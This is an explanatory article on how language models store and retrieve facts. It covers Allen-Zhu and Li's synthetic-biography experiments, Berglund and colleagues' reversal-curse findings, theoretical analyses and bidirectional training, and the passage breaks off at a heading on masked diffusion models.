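# Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's knowledge-extraction experiments and the reversal curse

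## How a model can memorize a fact and still fail to retrieve it

After training on a fact stated in one order, such as a person's name followed by a birth date, a language model usually cannot answer a question that runs the other way, from the date to the name. Two groups of researchers reported this weakness, called the reversal curse, in September 2023. One group, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reported it as part of a wider study of how language models store facts and what it takes to retrieve them. The study begins with a more basic failure, in which a model can reproduce a text almost word for word and still get simple questions about it wrong, even when the questions follow the order of the text.

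The models in question are autoregressive language models. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, give the quantity that training tries to make small. For one document of T tokens it is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p_\theta(x_1) + \log p_\theta(x_2\mid x_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})\big]$$

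where the x's are the document's tokens in order, θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and p is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading everything before it. The full loss is the sum of this over all documents. The formula has no term for facts. If a document contains the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", training pushes up the probability of "October" after the words "was born on". How the weights bring that about is left open, and much of what follows turns on this.

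Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining, the main stage, uses a large body of text. Finetuning follows, and is a much shorter stage that uses a narrower set of text, often questions paired with answers. Knowledge extraction means answering a question about a fact that appeared in the training data only as running text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorizing the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing that Paris is France's capital, however the fact is worded.

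Questions can also be forward or reverse. A forward question contains the item that came first in the training text, and its answer is the item that came later. For the sentence about Anya, "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" is a forward question, and "Who was born on October 2, 1996?" is a reverse question.

### Biographies of people who do not exist

Allen-Zhu is a research scientist at FAIR, an AI research laboratory at Meta, and previously worked at Microsoft Research, according to a speaker biography, Yale FDS's *Zeyuan Allen-Zhu*. The announcement of a talk by Li, MBZUAI's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), lists Li as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. *Physics of Language Models* is the title of a series of papers. According to the abstract of a conference tutorial, ICML's *Physics of Language Models*, the series aims to find laws that hold for all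 language models, by training on synthetic data that the experimenter controls.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) use synthetic data in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, because nobody can tell how a model trained on internet text learned to answer a question. In their example, a model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted the answer from a biography, or it may have seen that exact question and its answer in training. Filtering the question out of the data does not solve the problem, because the same question may remain in French, in broken English, or as a question about where Lincoln grew up.

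Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person in their main dataset, bioS, has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The first five are chosen at random, and the last is the city of the employer's headquarters. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and a program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only once, at the start. For example, Anya Briar Forger's biography gives her birth date, then her birth city (Princeton), university (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and employer's city (Menlo Park). From the second sentence on, it uses "she" instead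 of her name.

A second dataset, bioR, describes the same people in more natural prose. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person's facts to Llama, Meta's language model, asked for a biography of about 50 words, and repeated the request until the biography contained all six attributes. In bioR, the order of the facts varies from person to person.

The test uses six forward questions about each person, one per attribute, and counts only exact answers. Pretraining includes every biography. Finetuning uses the questions and answers for half of the people, and the other half are held out for scoring. Finetuning teaches the model what the questions look like, but the answers for the held-out people appear only in their biographies, so a good score shows that the model can extract facts it learned in pretraining.

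### Near-perfect memory, poor answers

After pretraining on the basic version of bioS, a model with 124 million parameters correctly predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99% of the time. After finetuning on questions about half of the people, it answered questions about that half almost perfectly but averaged 9.7% accuracy on the other half.

Even that average overstates how well the model retrieves facts. More than half of it comes from the 33% accuracy on birth dates, the one attribute that directly follows the name. Always answering New York would score 13.7% on the employer's city.

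Using a larger model and repeating the data more did not help. A model with 682 million parameters, almost 7,000 for every person in the data, still failed after 1,350 exposures to each person. The model was not simply forgetting its pretraining during finetuning, either. When Allen-Zhu and Li used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small additions to them, accuracy on held-out people rose only slightly.

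Knowledge augmentation did help. This means giving the same facts several times in training, in different wordings or sentence orders. The results on bioS were as follows.

| Training on bioS | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, fixed order | 41% |
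| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, fixed order, mixed training | 86.6% |

Shuffling the sentences of a single biography once makes its facts harder to retrieve, probably because the birth date no longer reliably appears beside the name. Training on the same sentences in five different orders improves retrieval more than training on five rewordings in one order. Using the full name instead of a pronoun in every sentence also helps.

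The benefit of rewording alone is less certain for larger models and harder material. Lee and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo-2, an open language model, on recent court opinions, medical case reports and computer science papers. They found that paraphrases helped mainly when the model processed little text per training step. In the test closest to ordinary pretraining, with the total amount of text held equal, the model scored 37.2% on multiple-choice questions about stated facts when trained on repeated originals and 37.5% when trained on nine paraphrases. It scored 42.3% when the originals were replaced with blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages on the same content. The kind of variety therefore matters, and rewording alone may not provide enough of it for complex documents.

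Mixed training, the last row of the table, doesn't require varied biographies. The model sees everyone's biography and the questions about half of the people at the same time, instead of one after the other. Its accuracy on questions about the held-out half was 86.6% with single bioS biographies and 77.7% with single bioR biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the learning process and found that the model first learned the answers for the people it had questions about, then memorized their biographies, then memorized those of the held-out people, and finally learned to answer questions about them. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by starting with past exam questions. Mixed training also needed many questions, which made up 80% of the training text in the main runs, and accuracy fell when there were fewer.

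Mixing biographies with question-and-answer pairs in training can hurt recall when a model has little spare capacity. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained a model of 35 million parameters on 15,000 invented people, a number they chose to strain its capacity. Trained on biographies alone, the model could complete 83.8% of the facts in biographical text. When they added question-and-answer pairs covering the same facts, that fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was close to 100%. The model was storing the same facts twice, and the two copies competed for its limited capacity.

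### Where the facts are in the model

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why augmentation works. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to test what information those states contain.

For the position-based probe, Allen-Zhu and Li freeze the pretrained model, apart from a very small adjustment to its input layer, and feed it a biography. At six places in the text, each just before an attribute, they train a linear classifier on the model's final layer to predict all the attributes that haven't appeared yet. If the classifier can predict Meta Platforms at the first place, when the model has read little more than Anya's name, then the name alone is enough for the model to retrieve her employer.

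In the model trained on single biographies, the name alone is not enough to predict the employer. Accuracy for the employer stays at about 2%, compared with 1.5% for guessing, until the token just before the employer appears, where it jumps to nearly 100%. The preceding text includes a birth date, birth city, university and major, which together identify Anya among 100,000 people as surely as her name does. Because the model predicts the employer correctly and the training loss is low, training doesn't push the model to link the employer to her name.

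Training on five shuffled biographies per person removes this shortcut. The employer may appear before or after the university, or even as the first fact, so only the name always precedes it. In a model trained on such data, the probe can recover all six attributes almost perfectly from the first position tested.

The query-based probe takes only the person's full name as input, without the biography, between a start marker and an end marker. The classifier uses the final layer at the end marker. Across datasets with different augmentations, the probe's accuracy closely tracks the finetuned model's accuracy on held-out people.

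This explains why finetuning succeeds in one case and fails in the other. Finetuning on half of the people teaches the model the form of the questions and answers but adds nothing about Anya, who is in the other half. The question about her employer contains her name but not her birth date, university or major, which the single-biography model used as cues for Meta Platforms. This account fits research on how models look up facts, which Zucchet and colleagues summarize. The early part of the network combines the tokens of a name into one representation at the last of those tokens, the following layers use it to look up stored information about that person, and a late layer selects the item needed to continue the text. If the model has not linked the employer to the name, this lookup does not retrieve it.

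The same pattern appears between pairs of attributes. In a variant of bioS where the employer always comes before the employer's city, the probe predicts the city much better once the model has processed the employer, even with several biographies per person.

One later result is only an apparent counterexample. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorize 100 invented pairs for each of five relations, each written as a name, a meaningless token and an answer. They then finetuned it on ordinary questions about 50 of the pairs, all in a single wording, and it reached 76% accuracy without any rewording of the memorized text. But in these pairs the name is right beside the answer, and there are no other facts the model could use. The birth date in bioS, the only attribute that finetuning partly recovered, is in the same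 position. The model had also already gone through ordinary pretraining, and earlier training on other facts turns out to help retrieval a great deal.

### Help from other people's biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding a second group of 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original group kept one biography each, and the finetuning questions were only about celebrities. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8% on bioS (the version with each biography shuffled once) and from 10.0% to 76.3% on bioR. Probing showed that, as before, the model now encoded facts about people with a single biography at their names.

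The celebrity biographies help more when they resemble the single biographies. Replacing them with Wikipedia articles and books produced no gain, and the gain was smaller when the single biographies kept a fixed sentence order while the celebrity biographies did not.

Jang, Kim and Lee isolate a related effect in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026). They first trained two copies of a model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw only statements, while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both then received identical training on new capitals, as statements only, and could complete those statements more than 99% of the time. On a list-style prompt that neither had seen, the first copy gave the right capital 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts left the first copy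 at zero. A fresh copy that practiced with wrong capitals still reached 63.9%, so part of what carries over is the form of the request, regardless of the facts. This obstacle is separate from the one in bioS, where the model still failed to answer after finetuning on the question form.

Large commercial models show a similar gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them reverse questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without first working through intermediate steps. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those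 from popular pages, but it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% from popular ones. This would be expected if popular facts appear in more wordings and orders, but Calderon and colleagues could not check because they had no access to the training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li's own scores measure only forward questions, since all six of their questions start from the name. In the shuffled biographies behind the 96.6% figure, the order of the attributes changes, but the name still comes before every one of them. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) reports that accuracy on the same kind of data was close to zero for inverse search, which means finding the person from the attributes.

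## Two 2023 experiments on facts asked in reverse

In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li test inverse search on the bioS biographies with ten questions. They use five sets of clues, and with each set they ask once for the person's first name and once for the full name:

- the birth date
- the birth date and birth city
- the university, major and employer
- the university, major, employer and birth city
- all six attributes

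As with forward questions, Allen-Zhu and Li finetuned the model on questions and answers for half of the people and tested it on the other half. They also tried mixed training, which had let models answer forward questions when each person had only one biography. They set the share of questions in the training data at 50% and at 80%, and reported the better result.

Accuracy on held-out people was close to zero with both methods. Augmentation made no difference, even though it had raised accuracy on forward questions to 96.6%. The models failed even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Accuracy also stayed near zero when Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the test with up to 5 million people and models about 5.5 times larger, on data where each biography could take more than 15 billion forms.

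Some of these questions have more than one correct answer, but that can't explain the result. The dataset has 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, so many people share a date. Suppose a perfect lookup table answers each birth-date question by picking one of the people born on that date. On average, it gets one person right for every date in use, and its expected score is

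$$\frac{67{,}200}{100{,}000}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{67{,}200}\right)^{100{,}000}\right]\approx 0.52$$

where the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person has a given birth date. A perfect lookup by date alone would therefore score about 52%. With the birth city added, there are more than 13 million combinations, and the score would be above 99%.

Allen-Zhu and Li also built four versions of bioS in which the name comes later. The first three put it in the second sentence, in the third, or at the end of the biography. The fourth also puts it at the end, but shuffles the sentences before it. A biography in the last two versions ends with "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger." After training on these texts, the models did better on the same ten questions about held-out people, so neither the form of the questions nor the difficulty of producing a name was the obstacle.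 Allen-Zhu and Li point out that these questions no longer count as inverse search, because the training text gives the attributes first.

Only the name's first appearance matters. In one of the augmented datasets that failed, every sentence opens with the full name, so Anya's name appears both before and after her birth date. This didn't help, probably because a model can predict a name that has already appeared by copying it, without using the birth date.

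Inverse search is harder in this respect than another task in Part 3.2, which asks whether a person was born in an even month. On that task, accuracy on held-out people rises from 60.4% to 95.3% as the number of people in the finetuning questions grows from 2,500 to 50,000. With 10,000 people, accuracy rises from 75.9% to 94.2% if the model writes out the month before answering, a form of chain of thought.

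### Invented celebrities and reversed instructions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure by finetuning existing models instead of training new ones. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and divided the facts into three groups of 30. The name always came before the description in the first group and after it in the second. The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that such facts can appear either way around. They did not use this group for testing. Every fact had 30 paraphrases in each order it appeared in.

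They then tested the models with new wordings in both directions. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because only exact answers count, and a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

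An exact-answer test could miss partial learning, where a model becomes slightly more likely to produce the right name but still gives a different answer. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues gave the models descriptions from the name-first group and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the finetuning data. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 finetuned models, three at each of four sizes. Each comparison covered only 30 facts, so a single one could have missed a small effect. But in 11 of the 12 models, the random name was on average slightly more likely than the correct one, which is hard to reconcile with even weak learning in the reverse direction.

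Changing the training settings didn't help, and neither did switching to Llama-1. A larger dataset, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, also left reverse accuracy at 0.0%.

Another experiment replaced facts with instructions. Berglund and colleagues finetuned Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions. One version of the data put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). For 1,000 of the instructions, the data also included an example of the question followed by its answer. The models were tested on the questions from the other 100. Models trained on question-first instructions answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly. Models trained on answer-first instructions answered less than 7% correctly, which Berglund and colleagues attribute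 to chance.

The reversal curse applies to facts a model learned in training, not to facts in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each fact about a celebrity in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked GPT-3 models about it in reverse. Accuracy was 100% in almost every case, and even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96.7%.

### How the two experiments fit together

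Berglund and colleagues posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv a few days before Allen-Zhu and Li posted Part 3.2 there on September 25, 2023. Part 3.2 had circulated inside Meta on September 18. Each group treats the other's paper as concurrent work. Berglund and colleagues write that Allen-Zhu and Li "found the same phenomenon", and Allen-Zhu and Li credit Berglund and colleagues in a footnote with similar results and with the name "reversal curse".

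| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Berglund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pretraining from scratch, then finetuning; also mixed training | Finetuning of existing models |
| Amount of data | 100,000 to 5 million people, six attributes each | 30 to 100 facts per group; 1,100 instructions |
| Largest model | About 5.5 times the size of the smallest GPT-2 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
| Measure | Exact answers about held-out people | Exact answers to new wordings; probability of the correct name |
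| Directions tested | Attributes to name, after name-first training | Both directions, after training in either order |
| Help with reversal | Reverse questions about half of the people | Other facts stated in both orders |
| Claim | Impossible unless the training text has the reverse order | No reversal in any setup tried |

Each experiment addresses a weakness in the other. Berglund and colleagues add thirty facts by finetuning, which poorly imitates how a model learns most of what it knows, but Allen-Zhu and Li find the same failure when the facts are part of pretraining. Their models are small, but Berglund and colleagues get the same result with a model hundreds of times larger.

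The two papers' findings on augmentation are compatible because they concern different kinds of question. Rewording and shuffling, the main remedy in Part 3.1, help with forward questions. They do nothing for reverse questions, as Berglund and colleagues report, because the name still comes first in every version. Stating the fact in the other order does help, as the relocated names in bioS show. In the celebrity experiment, GPT-3 could likewise supply a name from a description 96.7% of the time when the description came first in training, but never when the name came first.

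Allen-Zhu and Li found in Part 3.1 that varied biographies of some people help a model answer forward questions about others. Reverse questions don't get this benefit. In mixed training, the models learned from name-first biographies and attribute-first questions about the same half of the people, and still could not answer reverse questions about the other half. On a slide about this experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li call reverse finetuning data "useless". Training on some celebrities' facts in both orders didn't help models answer reverse questions about other celebrities either. A model's ability to answer a question about a fact depends on whether the training text states that fact in the order of the question.

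### Evidence from influence functions

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) had provided evidence a month earlier on how large models learn during pretraining, which neither experiment tested. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much its output would change if its training data contained one more text. Grosse and colleagues applied the method to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic, an AI company.

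In one test, Grosse and colleagues used the invented statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They measured how strongly various training texts would affect the probability of the name, given the words before it. Texts that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence in many different wordings. Texts that began with the name had much less influence, and it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the reference to the presidency. These texts therefore made the name itself more likely but taught the model nothing about who held the office.

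The effect extends to translation. One training text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence score of 0.116 for a prompt that asks for a Mandarin version of an English passage. When the order within each pair was swapped, the score fell to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

These results suggest that the curse also affects pretraining in large models, but the evidence is indirect. Influence functions approximate the effect of a small change to a model that has finished training. Grosse and colleagues warn that models might still learn to generalize across word orders through processes the approximation misses.

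### How strong a conclusion the tests support

The wording of Part 3.2 became stronger over time. In the first version, Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model "cannot perform an inverse knowledge search unless the knowledge was pretrained in reverse order". In the second, they write that models cannot do it, "period", and the slides call it "impossible, period". Both the second version and the slides still make an exception for knowledge that the training data already contains in reverse.

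Berglund and colleagues are more careful, saying that a negative result is difficult to prove rigorously because they may have missed a setup that avoids the curse. They base their conclusion on the lack of any improvement with model size, the probabilities of the correct names, and independent evidence from other methods.

Both papers study autoregressive models with ordinary left-to-right training. For such models, the results support the claim that if the training text gives a fact in only one order, the model will not be able to answer directly in the other, and that more rewordings or a larger model of the same kind will not change this. Neither paper proves mathematically that reversal is impossible, and the experiments leave open whether a different training method would avoid the problem.

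### Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Both teams also looked for the reversal curse in the commercial models of 2023. Berglund and colleagues took 1,000 popular celebrities from the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

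The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. Berglund and colleagues also scored the reverse questions generously. Because a parent may have several children, they asked each question ten times and counted it as a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. However, GPT-4 may have withheld some answers because of finetuning meant to protect people's privacy. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such finetuning, were also much better at naming parents than children.

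Allen-Zhu and Li ran four comparisons on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between June and September 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li give these scores for GPT-4:

| Task | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Next or previous sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Birth date from name, or name from birth date, for people on Wikipedia | 99% | 42% |
| Last or first character of a four-character Chinese idiom | 90.6% | 17.6% |
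| Next or previous line of a well-known Chinese poem | 66.5% | 7.3% |

GPT-4 scored 65.9% on forward recall of *Pride and Prejudice*, up from 14.4% for GPT-3.5, but only 0.8% on reverse recall, up from 0.5%. On the five other Jane Austen novels, GPT-4 scored between 31.7% and 42.7% forward and below 1% in reverse.

Allen-Zhu and Li included the idioms and poems because most people would also struggle to recall the sentence before a given one in a novel. They estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education could supply the first character of more than 80% of the idioms, though they did not test this on people. The Wikipedia test has a selection effect like the one in the celebrity test, because it includes only 4,779 people whose birth dates GPT-3.5 had already given correctly. High forward scores were therefore to be expected. The test also gives half credit for a partly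 correct answer, such as the right first name with the wrong last name.

Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from the celebrity test tentative, and Allen-Zhu and Li describe their own tests as illustrative. Both teams are cautious because outsiders don't know what text the models were trained on. A correct answer to a reverse question may mean only that the fact also appeared in that order in the training data. The 42% on Wikipedia biographies is therefore compatible with the near-total failure in bioS, since a web page that lists famous people by birthday puts the date before the name.

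## Why learning one direction does not teach the other

Much of the reversal curse follows from the training objective, which is to predict each token from the ones before it. When a training text puts A before B, training raises p(B|A), the probability the model gives B after reading A. The loss for that text has no term for p(A|B), so that text does not train the model to predict A after reading B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this explanation.

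In probability theory the two quantities are linked:

$$p(A,B) = p(A)\,p(B\mid A) = p(B)\,p(A\mid B)$$

A model whose probabilities followed this rule exactly could calculate p(A|B) from the other three quantities. But a neural network computes each probability separately from its weights, and training on texts with A before B adjusts only the middle expression. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem, in which a model can be excellent at predicting a text's tokens in the order used for training but poor at predicting them in other orders.

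### A toy model

A made-up example, far simpler than a real language model, shows the effect in numbers. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible tokens and consists of a single table of scores. Each row stands for the token just read, and each column for a token that could come next. If s(x,y) is the score in row x and column y, the model computes

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{\sum_z e^{s(x,z)}}$$

All scores start at 0, so every token has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Training on the text "A B" then raises the score in row A, column B. If it reaches 10 and the other scores stay at 0,

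$$p(B\mid A)=\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999}\approx 0.96 \qquad\qquad p(A\mid B)=\frac{e^{0}}{1000\,e^{0}}=0.001$$

Further training on "A B" raises the score for B in row A and, in practice, lowers the other scores in that row. This brings p(B|A) closer to 1 but leaves p(A|B) at 0.001, because p(A|B) depends only on row B, which training on this text never changes. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for a simplified one-layer transformer trained on two-token texts in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*.

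### Proofs for simple models

Real models represent tokens as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and use shared weights to compute scores from them, rather than storing a separate score for every pair of tokens. Training on one pair could therefore change the score of another, including its reverse.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove that this does not help in two simple cases. One is a bilinear model, where the score of token y after token x is

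$$s(x,y)=x^{\top}\Theta\,y$$

Here x and y are the tokens' embeddings, which are random and fixed, and Θ is a matrix of weights. The matrix need not be symmetric, so s(x,y) and s(y,x) can differ. The training data contain many pairs in both orders, which could be evidence that the orders are equivalent. One other pair appears in only one order. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, with high probability the training loss can fall arbitrarily low while the probability of the missing reverse stays below 2/m, where m is the number of tokens.

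The other case is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above chance in the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a similar proof, in which training only in the forward direction leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero.

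The transformer proof assumes that the weights start at zero and that each entity and relation is a single token. It also tracks a combined table of scores, much like the one in the toy model, instead of the separate embeddings and weights that produce it. The proof therefore doesn't cover names that span several tokens or anything that might happen across many layers. Zhu and colleagues partly address this with an experiment on a 24-layer model, which they trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. When tested on those 60 pairs in the untrained order, the model did no better than guessing.

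### Can a transformer learn to reverse facts?

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) show that an ordinary left-to-right transformer can learn reversal under special conditions. They gave every entity and relation its own embedding instead of a name made of tokens. They trained the model on facts about one set of entities in both orders and facts about another set in one order only. On the reversed facts left out of training, the model's mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1.

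This seems to contradict the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who also represented each entity by a single token. The results probably differ because of the amount of training. Wang and Sun used between 2,500 and 100,000 entities in the two-way set and trained for three million steps. The proofs show that learning A-to-B does not by itself produce B-to-A in the models they cover, but they do not rule out a larger model learning a general rule of reversal from enough examples.

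The ability disappeared when Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, like a first and last name, with each part shared by ten entities. None of the standard models they tried could then answer the reverse questions. They suggest two causes, both related to how a transformer represents an entity.

One explanation is that the model represents the same entity inconsistently. It builds a representation in its lower layers when it reads a name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce that name as an answer. If training doesn't connect the two, what the model learns about Mary Stone as an answer does not carry over to questions about her.

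The other is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another with a similar name. For two entities with representations a and b, one training step changes a by approximately

$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where L is the loss, η is the step size, and α and β are the internal activations that the two names produce. The first term is the intended update. The second comes from the other entity, and it grows with the overlap between the activations.

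To test these ideas, Wang and Sun changed the model so that it predicts the representation of the answer instead of its name. This makes the two roles of an entity consistent, and the model then learned to reverse facts to a considerable extent. Performance fell in deeper models and when more entities shared each part of a name, as expected if entanglement is a cause. Performance improved when they added memory layers, which keep the entities apart. However, the design requires knowing in advance where the model represents each entity and that every name belongs to exactly one entity. The experiments support the two proposed causes in an artificial setting, but do not show how much each contributes in large language models.

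### Questions that name both items

A model that fails a reverse question may still have learned the connection. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned several chat models on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, then asked both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

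| Order in the training text | Open, forward | Open, reverse | Multiple choice, forward | Multiple choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description, then name | 86.1 | 4.9 | 31.4 | 28.1 |

The scores for open questions give the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. For multiple choice, they give the percentage of questions answered correctly, and guessing would score 25.

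When the training text put the name before the description, the model could rarely produce the name from a description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. When the description came first, the model could produce the name, but it did little better than guessing when the same question included four options.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward starting from names. They asked models to write the most relevant fact before answering, and the models usually began that fact with a name, even when the question gave a description. One model had learned in training that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. Its training text gave the description before the name, so starting from a name did not help it recall the fact.

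These results suggest that models fail open reverse questions partly because of trouble with recall. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models store the link between a name and a description but have trouble recalling it backward. The results don't show that the models store the fact in a form independent of order. When the options include the correct name, a name-first model can recall the description for each name and compare it with the one in the question, using only the direction it learned.

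### Training with context on both sides

In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li blame left-to-right training for the failure of inverse search, but they argue that models like BERT do not solve the problem. BERT, a language model from 2018, learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. This includes predicting earlier words from later ones, which should prevent the curse if left-to-right prediction causes it, but they argue that such models have trouble even with forward questions.

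In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li changed their GPT-2 model so that every token could use the whole text, and called the result GBERT. To train it on the bioS biographies, they selected 15% of the words at random, hid most of these, and had the model predict the originals. They then tested it with the usual forward questions about held-out people, and even gave it the number of tokens in each answer. GBERT did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, with or without knowledge augmentation.

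Some words within an attribute can be predicted from the others. If training hides "Bellevue" but leaves "WA" visible, the model can use the state to predict the city without learning to link the city to the person. The month, day and year of a birth date are independent of one another, and many majors are a single word, so these attributes offer no such shortcut.

Kitouni and colleagues argue that the fixed masking rate is the problem. When training selects each word with a probability of 15%, it selects both words of a two-word attribute only 0.15² = 2.25% of the time, and all four words of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" about 0.05% of the time. An alternative is to draw a new rate r between 0 and 1 for each text. The chance of hiding all k words of an attribute is then

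$$\int_0^1 r^k\,dr=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is 33% for two words and 20% for four. The model must then often predict the attribute from the rest of the text.

Kitouni and colleagues tested this method on a version of bioS with 10,000 people. Their model found a person's full name from their birth date with 68% accuracy, compared with 0% for next-token training. Accuracy on these reverse questions kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. Their model with a fixed masking rate scored only 8% on the forward question about birth dates, which GBERT answered well, so other details of the models and training also matter.

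Lv and colleagues compared two training objectives on GLM, a language model that can use either next-token prediction or blank infilling. Blank infilling hides a stretch of text and trains the model to write it using the text on both sides. They finetuned two sizes of GLM on name-first descriptions of the invented celebrities and asked for the names. The smaller model scored 88% and the larger 74% with blank infilling, but both scored 0% with next-token prediction, as did two Llama models. A method that adapts Llama to a similar objective raised its reverse accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

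Even BERT can do well on reverse questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) finetuned a pretrained BERT on the celebrity data and measured 86.4% accuracy. The task was easier than GBERT's in some respects, because each text linked one name to one description and half of the facts appeared in both orders.

| | What training hides | What the test asks for | Accuracy |
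|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, GBERT | 15% of words | Six attributes from a name | Good for birth date and major, poor for the rest |
| Kitouni and colleagues | A random share of the text | Name from birth date | 68% |
| Lv and colleagues, GLM | Stretches of text | Name from description | 74% and 88% |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues, BERT | Random words | Name from description | 86.4% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in masking and task. GBERT did poorly on forward questions about attributes of several words, which does not show that two-way training fails on reverse questions. The other results show that it can succeed, so the claim that bidirectional models cannot help is too broad. But no experiment here tests the differences between GBERT and the pretrained BERT one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to pretraining,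 simpler texts or the facts that appeared in both orders.

### Masked diffusion models

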